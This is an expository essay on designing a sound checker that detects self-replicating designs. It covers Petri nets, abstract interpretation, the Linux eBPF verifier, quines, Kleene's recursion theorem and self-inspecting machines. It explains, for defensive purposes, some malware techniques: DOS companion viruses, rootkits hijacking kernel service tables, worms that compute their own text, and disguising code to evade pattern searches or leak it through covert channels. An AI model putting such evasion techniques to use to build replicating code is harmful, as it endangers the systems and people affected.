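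This test flags some designs that make only a few copies. If the site starts with three controllers, the net can reach two modules but never more than four. Jacob and colleagues suggest containing malware with a permit that works ten times. Such a permit behaves like a place with ten tokens that nothing refills. To detect such limits, a checker can test whether the number of modules can grow without bound. Richard Karp and Raymond Miller showed in 1969 that an algorithm can decide this for Petri nets, though none can for designs in general.

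The calculation can require a lot of memory, because coverability is EXPSPACE-complete. Richard Lipton proved in 1976 that on the hardest nets any algorithm needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the net, and Charles Rackoff proved in 1978 that an exponential amount is always enough. Many nets are much easier, as the factory example shows. A checker can set a memory limit and flag any design that exceeds it, which produces some false positives but never clears a replicator.

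The ban on new names also has drawbacks. The number of resources stays fixed, so the system can't create files. This excludes even the one-line Unix script, which generates a new file name for each copy. Programs also can't create a new private channel for the reply each time they call a service, as they normally would. The designer has to assign reply channels in advance, and if two programs share one, either may receive the other's answer.

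Petri nets also don't record which module holds which part, so the net above could combine a frame in one module with a controller in another a mile away. They also can't express a rule such as "build only when the bin is empty", because a transition can't test for the absence of tokens. The checker can leave out the condition and let the net build whether or not the bin is empty. Both simplifications allow more than the real machines can do, so they may cause false positives but not false negatives.

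### Choosing a design language

The site could let designers submit anything, including new materials, new kinds of machine and programs that write other programs. This gives them the most freedom, but the checker can then use only the tests for missing requirements, and it may have to flag an ordinary design because its controller is unusual.

A closed parts library is more restrictive. Designers choose from a fixed list of parts, operations and services, though they can use any number of each. If the rules only consume and produce countable items, as in the factory net, a checker with enough memory can decide exactly whether a design can replicate. This requires the library to be closed. A printer that accepts arbitrary drawings can make parts outside the library, so the library would also have to include a fixed list of drawings.

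A third possibility is a language in which every valid design has a built-in limit on growth. Suppose the module starts with 30 building grants. Building another module uses up one grant, and the parent and child divide the rest between them. The number of modules plus the number of unused grants is always 31, so there can't be more than 31 modules. The checker only has to confirm that no operation increases this total, and for more complicated designs it can use linear programming to search for a suitable total. Copying the grants instead of dividing them would break this limit, because they would then work like the generation counter that allows a billion machines.

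Grants work only if machines can't forge them and can't build without them. Jacob and colleagues set similar conditions for their access permits. No program may reconstruct a permit, and the check must be impossible to bypass. The language also rejects designs that are limited in some other way, such as by a shortage of controllers. A sensible compromise for the factory site is to require grants for anything that can assemble machines and use the closed library for everything else. Free-form submissions would then be exceptions, and their designers should expect more flags.

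### One missing service

The factory net cleared the module because nothing at the site made controllers. Now suppose the site's purchasing software orders a controller whenever the stock reaches zero. The net needs one more transition:

- Order controller: nothing → 1 controller

With steel and controllers both arriving automatically, the module can build copies of itself, and the number of modules can grow without bound. The algorithm's result was correct for the net it received, but that net left out the site's purchasing software. The omission is easy to make, because someone listing the machines at a factory might not think of the software as one of them.

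Computer viruses have exploited omissions like this. In DOS, an old operating system for personal computers, a user could start a program by typing its name without the ending. If two files had that name, DOS ran the one ending in .com rather than the one ending in .exe. A virus could leave EDIT.EXE untouched and save itself as EDIT.COM, and the next person who typed "edit" would run the virus. A checker that looked only for changes to existing programs would have missed this virus. Jacob and colleagues include such "companion viruses" in their model, but only after adding the file-naming system and the order of execution to the context.

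A design may also change the services in its environment. Jacob and colleagues describe rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's activity) that use an ordinary memory-allocation service to gain write access to the operating system's table of services, then substitute their own versions. An environment model that listed the memory service only as "allocates memory" would miss this, and the rest of its list would be out of date as soon as the rootkit ran.

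Leaving out a limit does much less harm than leaving out a service. On most Linux file systems, a file name can't be longer than 255 bytes. If the one-line Unix script is first named "virus", each copy adds five characters to the name, so it has to stop after 50 copies. If the model leaves out this limit, the checker will flag the script as a replicator, which is a false positive. If the model leaves out the nightly run, the checker will clear the script even on a system with no limit on names. The site's engineers should therefore list any service that might be available and leave out any limit that might not hold. They can also compare the model with the site's purchase records and network logs. If they find controllers that no listed service could have delivered, they should recheck every clearance that relied on the absence of controllers.

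## Building a check that never clears a replicator

Each test for a missing feature depends on the same short argument, in which F stands for the feature:

1. Every replicator in scope has F.
2. If a design has F, the detector reports it.
3. The detector hasn't reported F in this design, so the design isn't a replicator.

"In scope" covers the designs the site accepts and the surroundings in the environment model. For the factory module, F might be "the site can supply controllers without limit", since every working copy seems to need a controller. The detector would then search the environment model for anything that makes or delivers controllers.

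The reasoning is valid, so the checker is sound if both premises are true. Each premise needs its own proof, because a proof of one is no evidence for or against the other.

### How each premise can fail

The first premise fails if some replicator can do without F. Before electronics, automatic lathes followed the shape of a rotating metal cam. If the module's printer can make cams, a designer could replace the controller with a set of them, and the shortage of controllers would no longer limit replication. The detector's finding that nothing at the site supplies controllers would be correct, but the checker would still clear a replicator.

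The second premise fails if F is present but the detector misses it. Suppose the detector searches the suppliers' catalogues for the word "controller", and one supplier sells a pump test kit that contains a suitable controller but is listed without that word. The parts account can order the kit and the module's arms can open it, so the checker again clears a replicator.

Testing the checker on known replicators can expose either mistake but can't rule it out. Even if all 1,000 viruses in a security team's collection open their own files, a self-replicating program doesn't have to, because one built like a quine can rebuild its text from data it carries. A proof of necessity has to cover designs that nobody has thought of yet. This usually means deriving the proof from the rules of the design language, as Cotler and colleagues did for their cellular automaton.

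Choosing F involves a trade-off. Taking in matter is certainly necessary for a physical replicator, but every machine that makes anything does it too, so a test based on that feature would clear almost nothing. A test based on "stores a file of its own drawings" would clear far more designs, including replicators that copy themselves by inspecting their own parts. Useful features are narrower than the first and broader than the second.

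Both premises allow the detector to report F in designs that lack it. This allowance is necessary because exact detection of a feature such as "will eventually order a controller" would also require solving the halting problem. If the detector returns "don't know", the check must treat that as a report of F.

### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation is a way to build detectors that may over-report but never miss anything. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in *Abstract interpretation* (1977). It runs a simplified version of a program that represents all of the program's possible runs at once.

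Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation* describes the method as a theory of discrete dynamic systems in general, with programs as one example, so it also suits an assembler that works in distinct steps. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison of program analysis for software with Newtonian mechanics for machines and thermodynamics for chemical processes. In each case, engineers want to know what something will do before they run it.

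Here is a small example. Suppose the site's design language lets a program create a new program file only by copying an existing one, which rules out quines. A designer submits an updater that does the following:

1. Request maintenance mode, which lets the updater read every program file on the disk, including its own.
2. Compare its own file with a reference copy, and unlock the program folder if they match.
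3. Copy the file named in the job list into the program folder, under a new name.
4. Start the new file, then go back to step 3.

If the job list names the updater itself, each copy goes on to make more copies, so the updater is a replicator.

A **concrete state** is a complete description of the system at one moment, including the contents of disk and memory, the permissions, and the next instruction. A system has far too many concrete states to check one by one.

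The checker records only three facts about the updater: whether it can read its own code, whether it can write a file that the computer can run, and whether it can start that file. Each answer is either "no", meaning "certainly not so far", or "yes", meaning "possibly", so there are eight abstract states. The updater's abilities include those of any service that acts for it and any program it starts.

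In this design language, a new working updater can appear only if something reads an existing updater's file, writes it where it can run, and starts it. The checker can therefore clear a design if the entry for at least one of these three abilities stays at "no".

An abstraction function, α, takes a set of concrete states and gives the most precise abstract state that describes them all. A concretisation function, γ, takes an abstract state and gives every concrete state that fits it. For example, if the updater can read its own file but can't write or start anything, α turns that single concrete state into (yes, no, no). γ then turns (yes, no, no) into a huge set, which contains the original state along with states that have different job lists and different files on the disk. Applying α and then γ can add states, but it must never lose any of the original ones.

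**Abstract transitions.** Each real step, F, needs an abstract version, F#, that covers it. (This F is a step of the program, not the feature in the argument above.) For every abstract state z, the requirement is:

F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F#(z))

In words, take all the concrete states that z stands for and let each one take the real step. Every result must be among the states that F#(z) stands for. These rules meet the requirement for the updater:

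- Step 1: "read" becomes yes.
- Step 2: if "read" is yes, "write" becomes yes.
- Step 3: nothing changes.
- Step 4: if "write" is yes, "start" becomes yes.

The rule for step 2 leaves out the comparison with the reference copy, so the abstract updater can unlock the folder even when the files don't match. This is allowed because it only adds behaviour.

No rule changes a "yes" back to a "no", because a program might read its own file, keep the text in memory, give up permission to read and only then gain permission to write. A checker that tested only whether a program ever has all three permissions at once would wrongly clear it.

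**Iteration to a fixed point.** The checker applies all the rules to the current abstract state, keeps every "yes", and repeats.

| Round | Read own code | Write executable file | Start that file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no | no | no |
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |

Round 4 changes nothing, so the checker has reached a fixed point. The fixed point covers the program's starting state, and if it covers one state, it also covers any state that can come next. It therefore covers every state the program can reach. Each entry can change only once, so the table takes at most four rounds.

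All three entries are "yes", so the checker correctly flags the updater. If the site seals the program folder so that nothing can unlock it, step 2 has no effect and the table stops at (yes, no, no). The checker can then clear this version permanently after two rounds, which no trial run could do.

The check gives a false positive if the folder stays as it was originally but step 3 ignores the job list and always copies the pump driver, a short program that only runs a pump. The number of updaters then never rises, but the table is the same because it records that the updater can write and start a file, not which file. With a fourth entry for whether the new file might be an updater, the check would clear this design, and the engineers could add that entry after seeing the flag.

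### Widening

Three yes-or-no entries soon stop changing, but a count may keep growing. Suppose the checker also tracks the number of controllers in stock as a range, and the purchasing software orders one at a time. The range starts at 0 to 0, then becomes 0 to 1, then 0 to 2, and so on, so the checker never reaches a fixed point. Cousot and Cousot gave methods for handling such infinite sequences of rounds.

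Widening deliberately overestimates the range of possible stock levels so that the iteration stops. If the upper limit has risen since the last round, the checker replaces it with infinity. The range becomes "0 or more", and another delivery doesn't change it. The result is still sound because the wider range contains every real stock level.

Widening may discard a limit that matters. If the purchasing software stops ordering once the bin holds 100 controllers, "0 or more" is too pessimistic. The checker can often recover the limit by applying the real rule once more to the widened range. The software orders only when the stock is 99 or less, so a delivery leaves between 1 and 100 in the bin, and including the initial 0 gives a range of 0 to 100. This range doesn't limit the number of modules to 100, because the software reorders whenever a module takes a controller out of the bin.

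### Looking for behaviour instead of text

Security researchers have used abstract interpretation to find disguised versions of known malware. Signature-based antivirus software looks for stretches of code from known malware, so a malware writer can defeat it by rearranging the code. *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2007) proposed comparing programs by their effects on memory.

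Their method starts with a program's traces, the sequences of states it passes through. It discards the instructions and keeps the changes to memory. A program counts as infected if some part of it makes the same changes as the malware. In one example, a disguised virus subtracts 3 from a variable and then adds 3 back. The virus still makes all the original changes in the original order, with extra ones in between, so the method skips the extras and finds a match. If the malware writer has renamed the variables, the method renames them in order of first use, as V1, V2 and so on, so that both versions have the same names.

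For Dalla Preda and colleagues, a "sound" detector has no false positives and a "complete" one has no false negatives, so a replication checker needs what they call completeness. The terms can be confusing because their meaning depends on what the tool claims. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, traces the word "sound" to logic, where a sound system proves only valid arguments. A tool that claims a program is safe is therefore sound if every program it clears is safe, while a tool that claims a program is infected is sound if every program it flags is infected. Smaragdakis notes in a set of slides that a sound verifier is a complete bug finder.

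Dalla Preda and colleagues state the limits of their guarantees. The guarantees cover variants of a particular piece of malware, disguised in particular ways, and assume that the detector has perfect helpers, which the researchers call oracles. One oracle works out which instructions can follow which, and another decides whether a stretch of code leaves a value unchanged. Real helpers aren't perfect, and the researchers point out that even disassembling a program can be quite tricky.

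The paper tests this framework on the tool by Christodorescu and others that missed the Sober worm. With perfect oracles, the tool catches every variant that uses reordered code, junk instructions or renamed variables. It can miss variants that replace an instruction with an equivalent one, because it matches instructions by their main operator. For instance, if the malware computes x + x, the tool could miss a variant that computes 2 × x.

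This approach helps a replication checker more with the second premise than with the first. It shows how to recognise a feature despite superficial changes and how to state exactly which changes the proof covers. It can't show that a feature is necessary, because it starts from a list of known malware, and a new replicator won't be on any list.

### Soundiness

Most practical analysers aren't sound. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Communications of the ACM, 2015) reported that no realistic whole-program analyser was known to avoid deliberately unsound choices. It proposed the word "soundy" for an analyser that over-approximates most of a language but deliberately ignores some behaviour of a few features that experts know to be difficult.

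A typical example is eval, a JavaScript instruction that runs a piece of text as code. If a sound analyser can't work out the text in advance, it must assume that eval might do anything. One such instruction would change all three entries in the updater's table to "yes". Few large JavaScript programs avoid eval entirely, so a sound analyser could report little of use about most of them. Soundy analysers often treat eval as doing nothing unless they can work out the text.

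Published soundness proofs may not help, because they often cover a simplified language. An analysis that is sound for a restricted language typically isn't sound for the full one (Smaragdakis, 2016).

For most purposes this is a reasonable compromise. A code editor that misses a few suggestions is still useful, and so is a bug finder that misses a few bugs. False alarms also cause problems. Another opinion piece in Communications of the ACM argues that they don't cause catastrophes as missed violations do, but can be almost as bad in practice.

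The compromise is much worse for a replication checker. If a bug finder catches nine of ten designs with serious bugs, it prevents roughly nine tenths of the damage. If a replication checker catches nine of ten replicators, the tenth can still multiply until it has used up the site's materials, so catching the other nine has hardly helped. Running the same checker on each copy would not help either, because it would clear them all for the same reason it cleared the original.

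Replicators are likely to use the features that soundy tools ignore. Eval turns data into running code, much like a module that reads a drawing and builds the object shown. An analyser that treats eval as doing nothing therefore leaves out the step that the replication checker is supposed to find.

Every checker is soundy to some degree, since no environment model includes everything. But a site that chooses its own design language can ban eval and anything like it, which the maker of a JavaScript analyser can't. A proof for the restricted language is then enough. The manifesto's advice to measure how often real programs use the ignored features is still useful, because here the measurement shows how many harmless designs the ban would reject.

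### Verifying the checker

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, already has a similar checker, called the verifier. The verifier analyses eBPF programs, which are small add-ons to the kernel, before they can run. It checks that each program uses memory safely and finishes on every input, and it rejects some safe programs along with the unsafe ones.

According to *Keel* (2026), some of these rejections happen because the verifier doesn't track how variables relate to each other. For example, if x is between 0 and 10 and y equals x, then y − x is always 0, but a checker that tracks only the two ranges will compute a range of −10 to 10. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) addresses a different source of imprecision: abstract states that describe no real state, such as a number that is at least 5 and at most 3. A path that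 leads only to such states can never happen, so the verifier can safely skip it.

The verifier has also accepted unsafe programs, which is more dangerous than rejecting safe ones. *BeePL* (2025) notes that earlier research and public vulnerability reports show both mistakes.

Two projects, BCF and PCB, reduced the false positives by letting a program come with a proof that a suspected problem can't occur. The kernel only has to check the proof, which allowed it to accept thousands of safe programs it had previously rejected. However, the proof checker then has to be correct. *Keel* reports 13 previously unknown bugs in BCF's proof checker, some of which could let unsafe programs through. It also shows how an attacker could forge a proof that a real problem can't occur. The *Keel* project replaced this proof checker with one it verified in Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical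 proofs.

Even a verified checker has parts that the proof doesn't cover. *CrossCheck I* (2026) describes a checker for claims about how long programs take to run, backed by 499 theorems in Lean. The code that reads the submitted file is unverified, and the link between calculated and actual running time is an assumption about the computer. A replication checker would have the same two gaps, in the software that reads the specification and in the environment model.

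The theorem also has to mean what its author intended, and *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out that a machine-checked proof is valuable only if it does. In Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose an engineer expresses "the design never exceeds its limit" as "the limit minus the number of copies is at least zero". This statement is true for every design, even one that makes a million copies when the limit is 50, so Lean would accept a proof of it that guarantees nothing. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) used automatic checks for errors like these and found 399 proven issues in published sets of Lean problems.

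Verification also takes a lot of work. The proofs and verified code behind the type-checker in *Type Safety via Hoare Logic with Separation and Pure Types* (2026) run to about 78,400 lines of Lean. Language models may reduce this work. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), a model with human guidance wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for one stage of a compiler. It used as a template a similar proof of about 4,200 lines, which had taken human experts several months to write. Nobody has to trust the model, because Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, rejects any invalid step.

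Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, had language models write the abstract transitions for software that verifies neural networks. The model proposes a rule, and the automatic solver Z3 either proves it sound for every abstract state or finds a counterexample, which is added to the next prompt. This produced a sound rule for HardSigmoid, a function made of straight-line pieces. The researchers knew of no earlier sound rule for that function.

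Z3 couldn't handle three smoother functions, so Gu and colleagues checked those rules by hand. One was GELU, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 and then rises, but the paper describes it as monotonic and so takes its values at the two ends of an input range as its lowest and highest. For inputs from −3 to 0, the values at the ends are about −0.004 and 0, but at x = −1 the function is about −0.16, which is outside that range. The rule as described is therefore unsound, even though it passed the hand check. For inputs from −3 to −1, the rule gives a lowest value that is higher than the highest, so a verifier that discards empty ranges would treat this case as impossible.

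## Testing for access to a self-description

The simplest test for a self-description searches the candidate design for a blueprint of that design and clears the design if it finds none. This test can wrongly clear a replicator, because some replicators store no blueprint and the search can miss one that is stored.

### Searching for a stored blueprint

In a program, the search looks for a copy of the source code or a long piece of text that repeats the surrounding code. In a machine, it compares the build files (drawings, parts lists and tool movements) with the machine's own specification. In a chemical system, it looks for templates, which are molecules whose sequence determines the sequence of the next molecule, as a strand of DNA does.

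The factory module fails this test because its memory contains drawings of the module. Suppose the designer deletes them and resubmits the design. The memory now holds drawings of individual "spare parts" and a long list of arm movements called "maintenance routine 7". No file shows a module, but if the arms carry out routine 7 on a full set of spare parts, they assemble one. According to Taylor, von Neumann thought a tape should list the steps of construction rather than the pieces and how they fit together. A search for something that looks like the machine would therefore miss the kind of description he recommended.

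### Quines and the recursion theorem

A program can also carry its own description in a form that is hard to recognise. A quine prints its own source code without opening any file. Here is one in English:

Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes the same instruction out again. In the programming language Python, a quine fits on one line:

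`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The first half of the program stores text under the name s. The second half prints s with a quoted copy of s in place of `%r`, which reproduces the original line. The program uses the text as von Neumann's machine uses its tape, once as a pattern to follow and once as material to copy.

A search for the complete source code inside this program finds nothing, because the stored text leaves itself out. A better search would look for text that resembles the code around it. The designer could evade that search by storing the text backwards or shifting every letter one place in the alphabet, then adding a line that undoes the change. Such disguises are unlimited, so no list of patterns covers them all.

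Thatcher showed in 1970 that a machine can use its hardware to produce a complete description of itself, even if its memory contains no description at the start. When triggered, some of the machine's circuits write a description of everything except themselves into its memory. These circuits are simple enough that the machine can compute their structure from what they wrote.

Kleene's second recursion theorem applies to any procedure T that takes the text of a program, p, and an input, i. For example, T might send p to another computer and start it there. For every such T, there is a program R that, given the input i, does whatever T does with R's own text and i.

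1. For any program text p, let S(p) be the text of a new program: "given i, run p on the pair (p, i)". Producing S(p) only takes pasting p into a template in two places.
2. Let V be the program that takes a pair (p, i), works out S(p), and then carries out T on S(p) and i.
3. Let R be S(V).
4. Given i, R runs V on the pair (V, i). V works out S(V), which is R's own text, and carries out T on that text and i.

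R never reads a file. The language only has to let programs handle program texts as data and run one program inside another, which every general-purpose language does. A program can therefore obtain its own text even without permission to read files. For example, if T sends p to every computer on a network and starts it, R is a worm, even though it never opens its own file.

Access to a self-description isn't enough for replication. Sipper describes a proof by Smith, using only ordinary computation theory, that the ability to carry out any computation is enough for self-reproducing machines to exist in cellular automata. That can't hold in every cellular automaton, because the one designed by Cotler and colleagues allows any computation but no proliferation. A head there can work out its own description but can't pass it to another head, so a test for access to a self-description would give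 a false positive.

### Machines that inspect themselves

A machine doesn't need to carry a description of itself if it can examine its own body. Von Neumann considered this and doubted that it would work, because copying a working machine this way means probing its parts, which may set some of them off and change the machine during the reading. Taylor quotes von Neumann's remark that descriptions are "quasi-quiescent", meaning that reading doesn't change them, whereas the originals are "live and reactive".

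His other reason was logical. He thought any procedure for copying a machine directly, without a description, would very likely fail, because it would probably run into a contradiction like Richard's paradox. That paradox starts with a list of every English phrase that defines an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. The phrase "the sequence whose nth digit differs from the nth digit of the sequence defined by the nth phrase on the list" seems to define such a sequence, so it should be on the list. But its sequence differs from the sequence defined by every phrase on the list.

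In the 1970s, Richard Laing designed machines that copy themselves by self-inspection. They consist of strings of simple components that slide along one another. Each component is either active or passive, and an active component can read the passive one it touches, change it, or move on to the next. Because the components being read are passive and respond only in fixed ways, this design avoids the problem of disturbing a live machine.

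The machine has four parts. A is a constructor that can build only certain helpers, B is a destroyer that removes strings, C is an optional extra string, and D is a general-purpose constructor. Freitas and Merkle describe the process.

1. A builds four helpers: an analyser, an inferrer, a second general-purpose constructor and a second destroyer.
2. The analyser identifies the components of A, B, C and D. The inferrer uses this information to direct the second constructor, which builds an emitter, a string that can write out a description.
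3. The emitter writes out a description of A, B, C and D.
4. The second destroyer removes the emitter.
5. B removes the four helpers.
6. D follows the description and builds a new A, B, C and D.
7. B removes the description.

The description exists only between steps 3 and 7, so you won't find it by searching the design before it runs or by searching the offspring. In other versions, the machine acts on each piece of information as soon as it arrives, so a complete description never exists.

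Laing's machine avoids the logical problem because it only lists its components. It doesn't have to predict its own behaviour, which is what leads to contradictions like the one in the halting problem. It also doesn't need a part that can examine itself, because the analyser is a temporary addition, and copying A is enough to give the offspring the means to build another analyser.

Real machines are harder to inspect. Freitas and Merkle note that inspection becomes more difficult as a machine gets more complex, or if it moves during inspection. They also quote Friedman's objection that self-inspection might be practical for a machine that can identify every part by its serial number, but not for a molecular machine whose sensors can't reach its internal structure. The factory module falls between these cases. A camera on one of its arms could measure the container and the other arm, but not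 the circuits inside the controller. If the site supplies controllers, however, the module only needs to read the part number on the case. A checker can therefore treat hidden structure as a barrier to self-description only if nothing supplies the hidden part ready-made.

Suthakorn and Chirikjian demonstrated self-inspection in hardware with a transistor circuit built from LEGO-based parts. Sensors observe the original's layout and feed it to the circuit itself, which turns it into assembly commands for a robotic system that builds the replica. No instructions for building the circuit are stored anywhere. The robotic system is not copied. Its designers regard it as a tool and compare it to a forest, which does not reproduce when the deer in it do. A checker would have to list the robotic system in the environment model.

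Self-inspection also weakens built-in limits on copying. Freitas and Merkle report Peter Silcox's warning that a self-inspecting machine passes on any changes to its body. If damage disables the part that limits replication, every later copy lacks the limit. A von Neumann machine with the same damage would build offspring with a working limit, as long as its tape was intact. Freitas and Merkle therefore recommend spreading the controls over many places in the machine, so that a copy without them doesn't work at all.

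### Copying from a template

Some copying methods use neither a description nor a detailed inspection. To cast a metal part, a foundry presses an existing part into sand and fills the hollow with molten metal. The sand records the shape without any file. Freitas and Merkle describe Chirikjian's proposal to use this method in a lunar factory that needs an electromagnetic railgun to spread its offspring across the Moon. The components of even one railgun would weigh hundreds of thousands of tons, too much to send from Earth, so the factory would arrive with a few sample components, make moulds from them, and cast thousands of copies. Finding no railgun drawings in the factory's memory would therefore not show that it couldn't make railguns.

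DNA works by template too. Its four units pair A with T and C with G. A strand reading ATTGC therefore collects partners reading TAACG, and after the two strands separate, TAACG collects partners that restore the original ATTGC. Sipper describes a formal version called typogenetics, in which a strand is both a set of instructions and the object they act on. Such a strand can replicate by forming a double strand that splits into two daughters. The strand serves as its own blueprint, so there is no separate one to find or delete.

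The frog-cell clusters of Kriegman and colleagues need even less. A round parent of about 3,000 cells pushes loose cells into piles as it moves, and piles that are large enough stick together and develop into new clusters. Lines that began with a round parent usually died out quickly. Using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of designs and keeps the best, the researchers found in simulation a C-shaped parent that extended the lines to great-great-grandchildren. The process still depends on people supplying fresh cells, and it stops when the clusters become too small to gather large enough piles.

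Each of these cells contains a frog's genome, so a search for templates would find something. But the parent doesn't copy its genome into the offspring, because the loose cells already have their own. New clusters form because the parent moves and the cells tend to stick together, neither of which is a stored plan.

### The case that accurate copying needs a recipe

A search for a coded description would at least have the right target if every replicator needed one. The physicist Chiara Marletto argues for something like this requirement in *Constructor Theory of Life* (2014). Constructor theory states the laws of physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. Marletto asks how something complex could reproduce accurately under "no-design laws", meaning laws that don't already contain the designs of living things.

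In a world where the design of a bacterium isn't built into the laws of nature or the raw materials, nothing makes one accurately in one step. It has to be made in many simple steps, and something has to specify the right ones. By assumption, the laws and raw materials don't, so the organism must carry the specification itself, as a recipe.

High accuracy also requires error correction. A recipe made of simple units allows this, because the organism can copy and check each unit separately. It then builds the rest of its offspring, which Marletto calls the vehicle, by following the recipe. The new vehicle isn't a copy of the old one, so a dent in the parent's vehicle doesn't reappear in the offspring's. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) presents this as a proof that von Neumann's arrangement is necessary, as well as sufficient, for accurate self-reproduction under no-design laws. The paper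 proposes experiments that could test the claim, though they wouldn't verify constructor theory as a whole.

The argument assumes that the object is complex, that its accuracy is high and can be improved, that it alone brings about the copy, and that nothing in its surroundings contains the design. These assumptions are reasonable for the origin of life, but a safety checker can't be built on them. A factory site is full of designs, such as those of the controllers its suppliers deliver, and the definition of a replicator counts copies made by the surroundings.

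A replicator also doesn't have to be accurate to be dangerous. Suppose a module attempts three copies before it wears out, and half of the attempts work. It leaves an average of 1.5 working copies, so if those copies are as capable as their parent, one module will have an average of about 190,000 working descendants in the thirtieth generation. Marletto's argument suggests that a design with no recipe will get worse over many generations if its surroundings contain only simple raw materials, but that isn't a reason to clear the design.

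Laing's machines don't contradict Marletto's argument, because they copy damage along with everything else and so lack the kind of accuracy the argument is about. They also operate in an idealised world where components are always read correctly.

### Telling a built machine from a copied one

If a module contains drawings of itself and makes another module, watching it may not show whether it used the drawings. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) gives a simple argument for this. The paper is an unreviewed preprint from November 2026, and Doubrovinski discloses that an AI system proposed and wrote the relevant definitions and proofs, but the proof of this result is short enough to check by hand.

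Suppose an object consists of a tape and a machine, both written as strings of digits, and has two offspring in each generation. Both offspring receive the parent's tape. In one world, each offspring's machine is built from the first three digits of the tape. In another, it is a copy of the parent's machine.

| Parent | Offspring if the machine is built from the tape | Offspring if the machine is copied |
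|---|---|---|
| Tape 10110, machine 101 | Tape 10110, machine 101 | Tape 10110, machine 101 |
| Tape 10110, machine 111 | Tape 10110, machine 101 | Tape 10110, machine 111 |

Starting from the parent in the first row, the two worlds produce identical family trees forever, so no measurement of the family tree can distinguish them. The difference shows only when someone changes the parent's machine, as in the second row, and checks what the offspring inherit.

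Doubrovinski uses such changes to define code and machine. A region of the parent counts as code if at least half of all possible changes to it can be recovered from the offspring. It counts as machine if the offspring contain almost no information about at least half of the changes. A self-reproducer must then proliferate and contain both kinds of region. It must also be possible to work out the machine from the code, and the code must stop spreading when the machine is removed.

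This definition is too narrow for a checker. It excludes a grid in which each cell adds up its four neighbours and keeps only whether the total is odd or even. Any pattern in that grid eventually appears in four separate copies, later in 16, and so on. Doubrovinski doesn't count this as self-reproduction because the grid does the copying, but a checker should flag every pattern in it. Laing's machine would probably fail the definition too, since it has no code from which the rest of the machine could be worked out. Doubrovinski only conjectures that even von Neumann's machine qualifies.

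Deleting the factory module's drawings will not stop it from building more modules if its arms have been measuring its own body. Engineers could check for this by moving a bolt hole on the module's container while leaving the drawings unchanged. If the hole also moves in the next module, the arms copied the body. If it doesn't, the module used the drawings that time, but it might still be able to measure itself once they are gone.

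### The repaired test

A sound test checks whether anything that might copy the design, including the design itself, could obtain enough information to rebuild it. The information may come from storage, self-inspection or the surroundings, and the checker clears the design only if it can rule out all three sources. The test must cover the surroundings because they can supply the self-reference, as they do in two of the four classes of virus that Jacob and colleagues describe.

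The test doesn't depend on which source a design uses, so disputes about how to classify replicators don't affect it. Taylor reports that other researchers thought Tierra's programs reproduce by self-inspection, while he argues that they are closer to von Neumann's machine with its tape. He adds that the two are hard to separate, because copying a tape is a kind of self-inspection. Either way, the program's text is available, and the checker should count it.

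How much information a self-description needs depends on what the surroundings provide. If a storeroom contains modules that are complete except for a fuse, "insert the fuse" is a sufficient description for making a working module. If the site provides only sand and metal ore, the description must include the full plans for a microchip. A checker therefore can't dismiss a description just because it is short.

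| Design | Source of the information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factory module with "maintenance routine 7" | Storage | Flag |
| The worm R | Text that it carries and pastes together | Flag |
| Laing's machine | Self-inspection | Flag |
| Frog-cell cluster in a dish of loose cells | Almost none needed, since the cells stick together by themselves | Flag |
| Steel bracket, on a site with no drawings of it and nothing that can measure or mould it | None | Clear |

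In software, this test flags almost any program that can read files. A program is usually stored as a file on the same disk as its data, so a text editor, compiler or backup tool that can open any file the user chooses can also open its own. Self-access is hard to rule out even for a pump driver that reads one number from a settings file. If the file's name arrives in a message, the checker has to allow for a message that names the driver's program file. If the name is fixed, someone may have replaced the settings file with a link to that program file.

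The test also flags most programs that can't open files. The computer has to load a program into memory to run it, and the program may be able to read that memory. Even if it can't, by the recursion theorem a program in any general-purpose language can be written to compute its own text. The flags are correct in that these programs could obtain their own text, but very few of them would ever replicate.

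A site can make the test more useful by controlling where descriptions can go. It can let the computer run program files without letting any program read them, and it can keep settings in a separate folder that allows no links. It also has to control outputs, and banning text wouldn't be enough because numbers can stand for letters. If a pump has 100 speed settings and its driver can choose a new one every second, the driver could send a 10-kilobyte program in a little over three hours. This is harmless if the signal goes only to the pump and nothing records it. Under these rules the checker can clear the pump driver, but it could no longer do so if someone installed a backup service that copies the program folder every night.

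## Testing for copying machinery

The test for a self-description flags almost every program, because almost every program could obtain its own text. To replicate, a design also needs copying machinery, which is whatever turns a description or an original into a second working instance. A design that can't reach any copying machinery can't replicate, even if it carries a complete description of itself.

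### Where the machinery can be

Something has to make the second instance, and something has to set it working.

| | Makes the second instance | Sets it working |
|---|---|---|
| **Program** | A copy command, a compiler, a routine that writes files | A start-up folder, a scheduler, a user who opens attachments |
| **Workshop** | Printers, mills, moulds, robot arms | An arm that connects the power |
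| **Cell** | Polymerases for the genome, ribosomes for the proteins | Division into two separate cells |

Any part of the copying machinery can belong to the surroundings. For example, an e-mail worm may depend on people opening attachments out of curiosity. The environment model should list this behavior as a service because, even though a given recipient might not open the attachment, some of a thousand will.

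A checker has to consider the machinery in a design together with what its surroundings supply. A bacteriophage, for example, is a genome in a protein shell. It has no ribosomes, so it can't make proteins by itself, but once its genome is inside a bacterium, the bacterium's ribosomes make the proteins for new phages. Some phages, including T4, carry the gene for their own DNA polymerase, while others use the host's. Neither the phage nor the bacterium alone has everything needed to make new phages.

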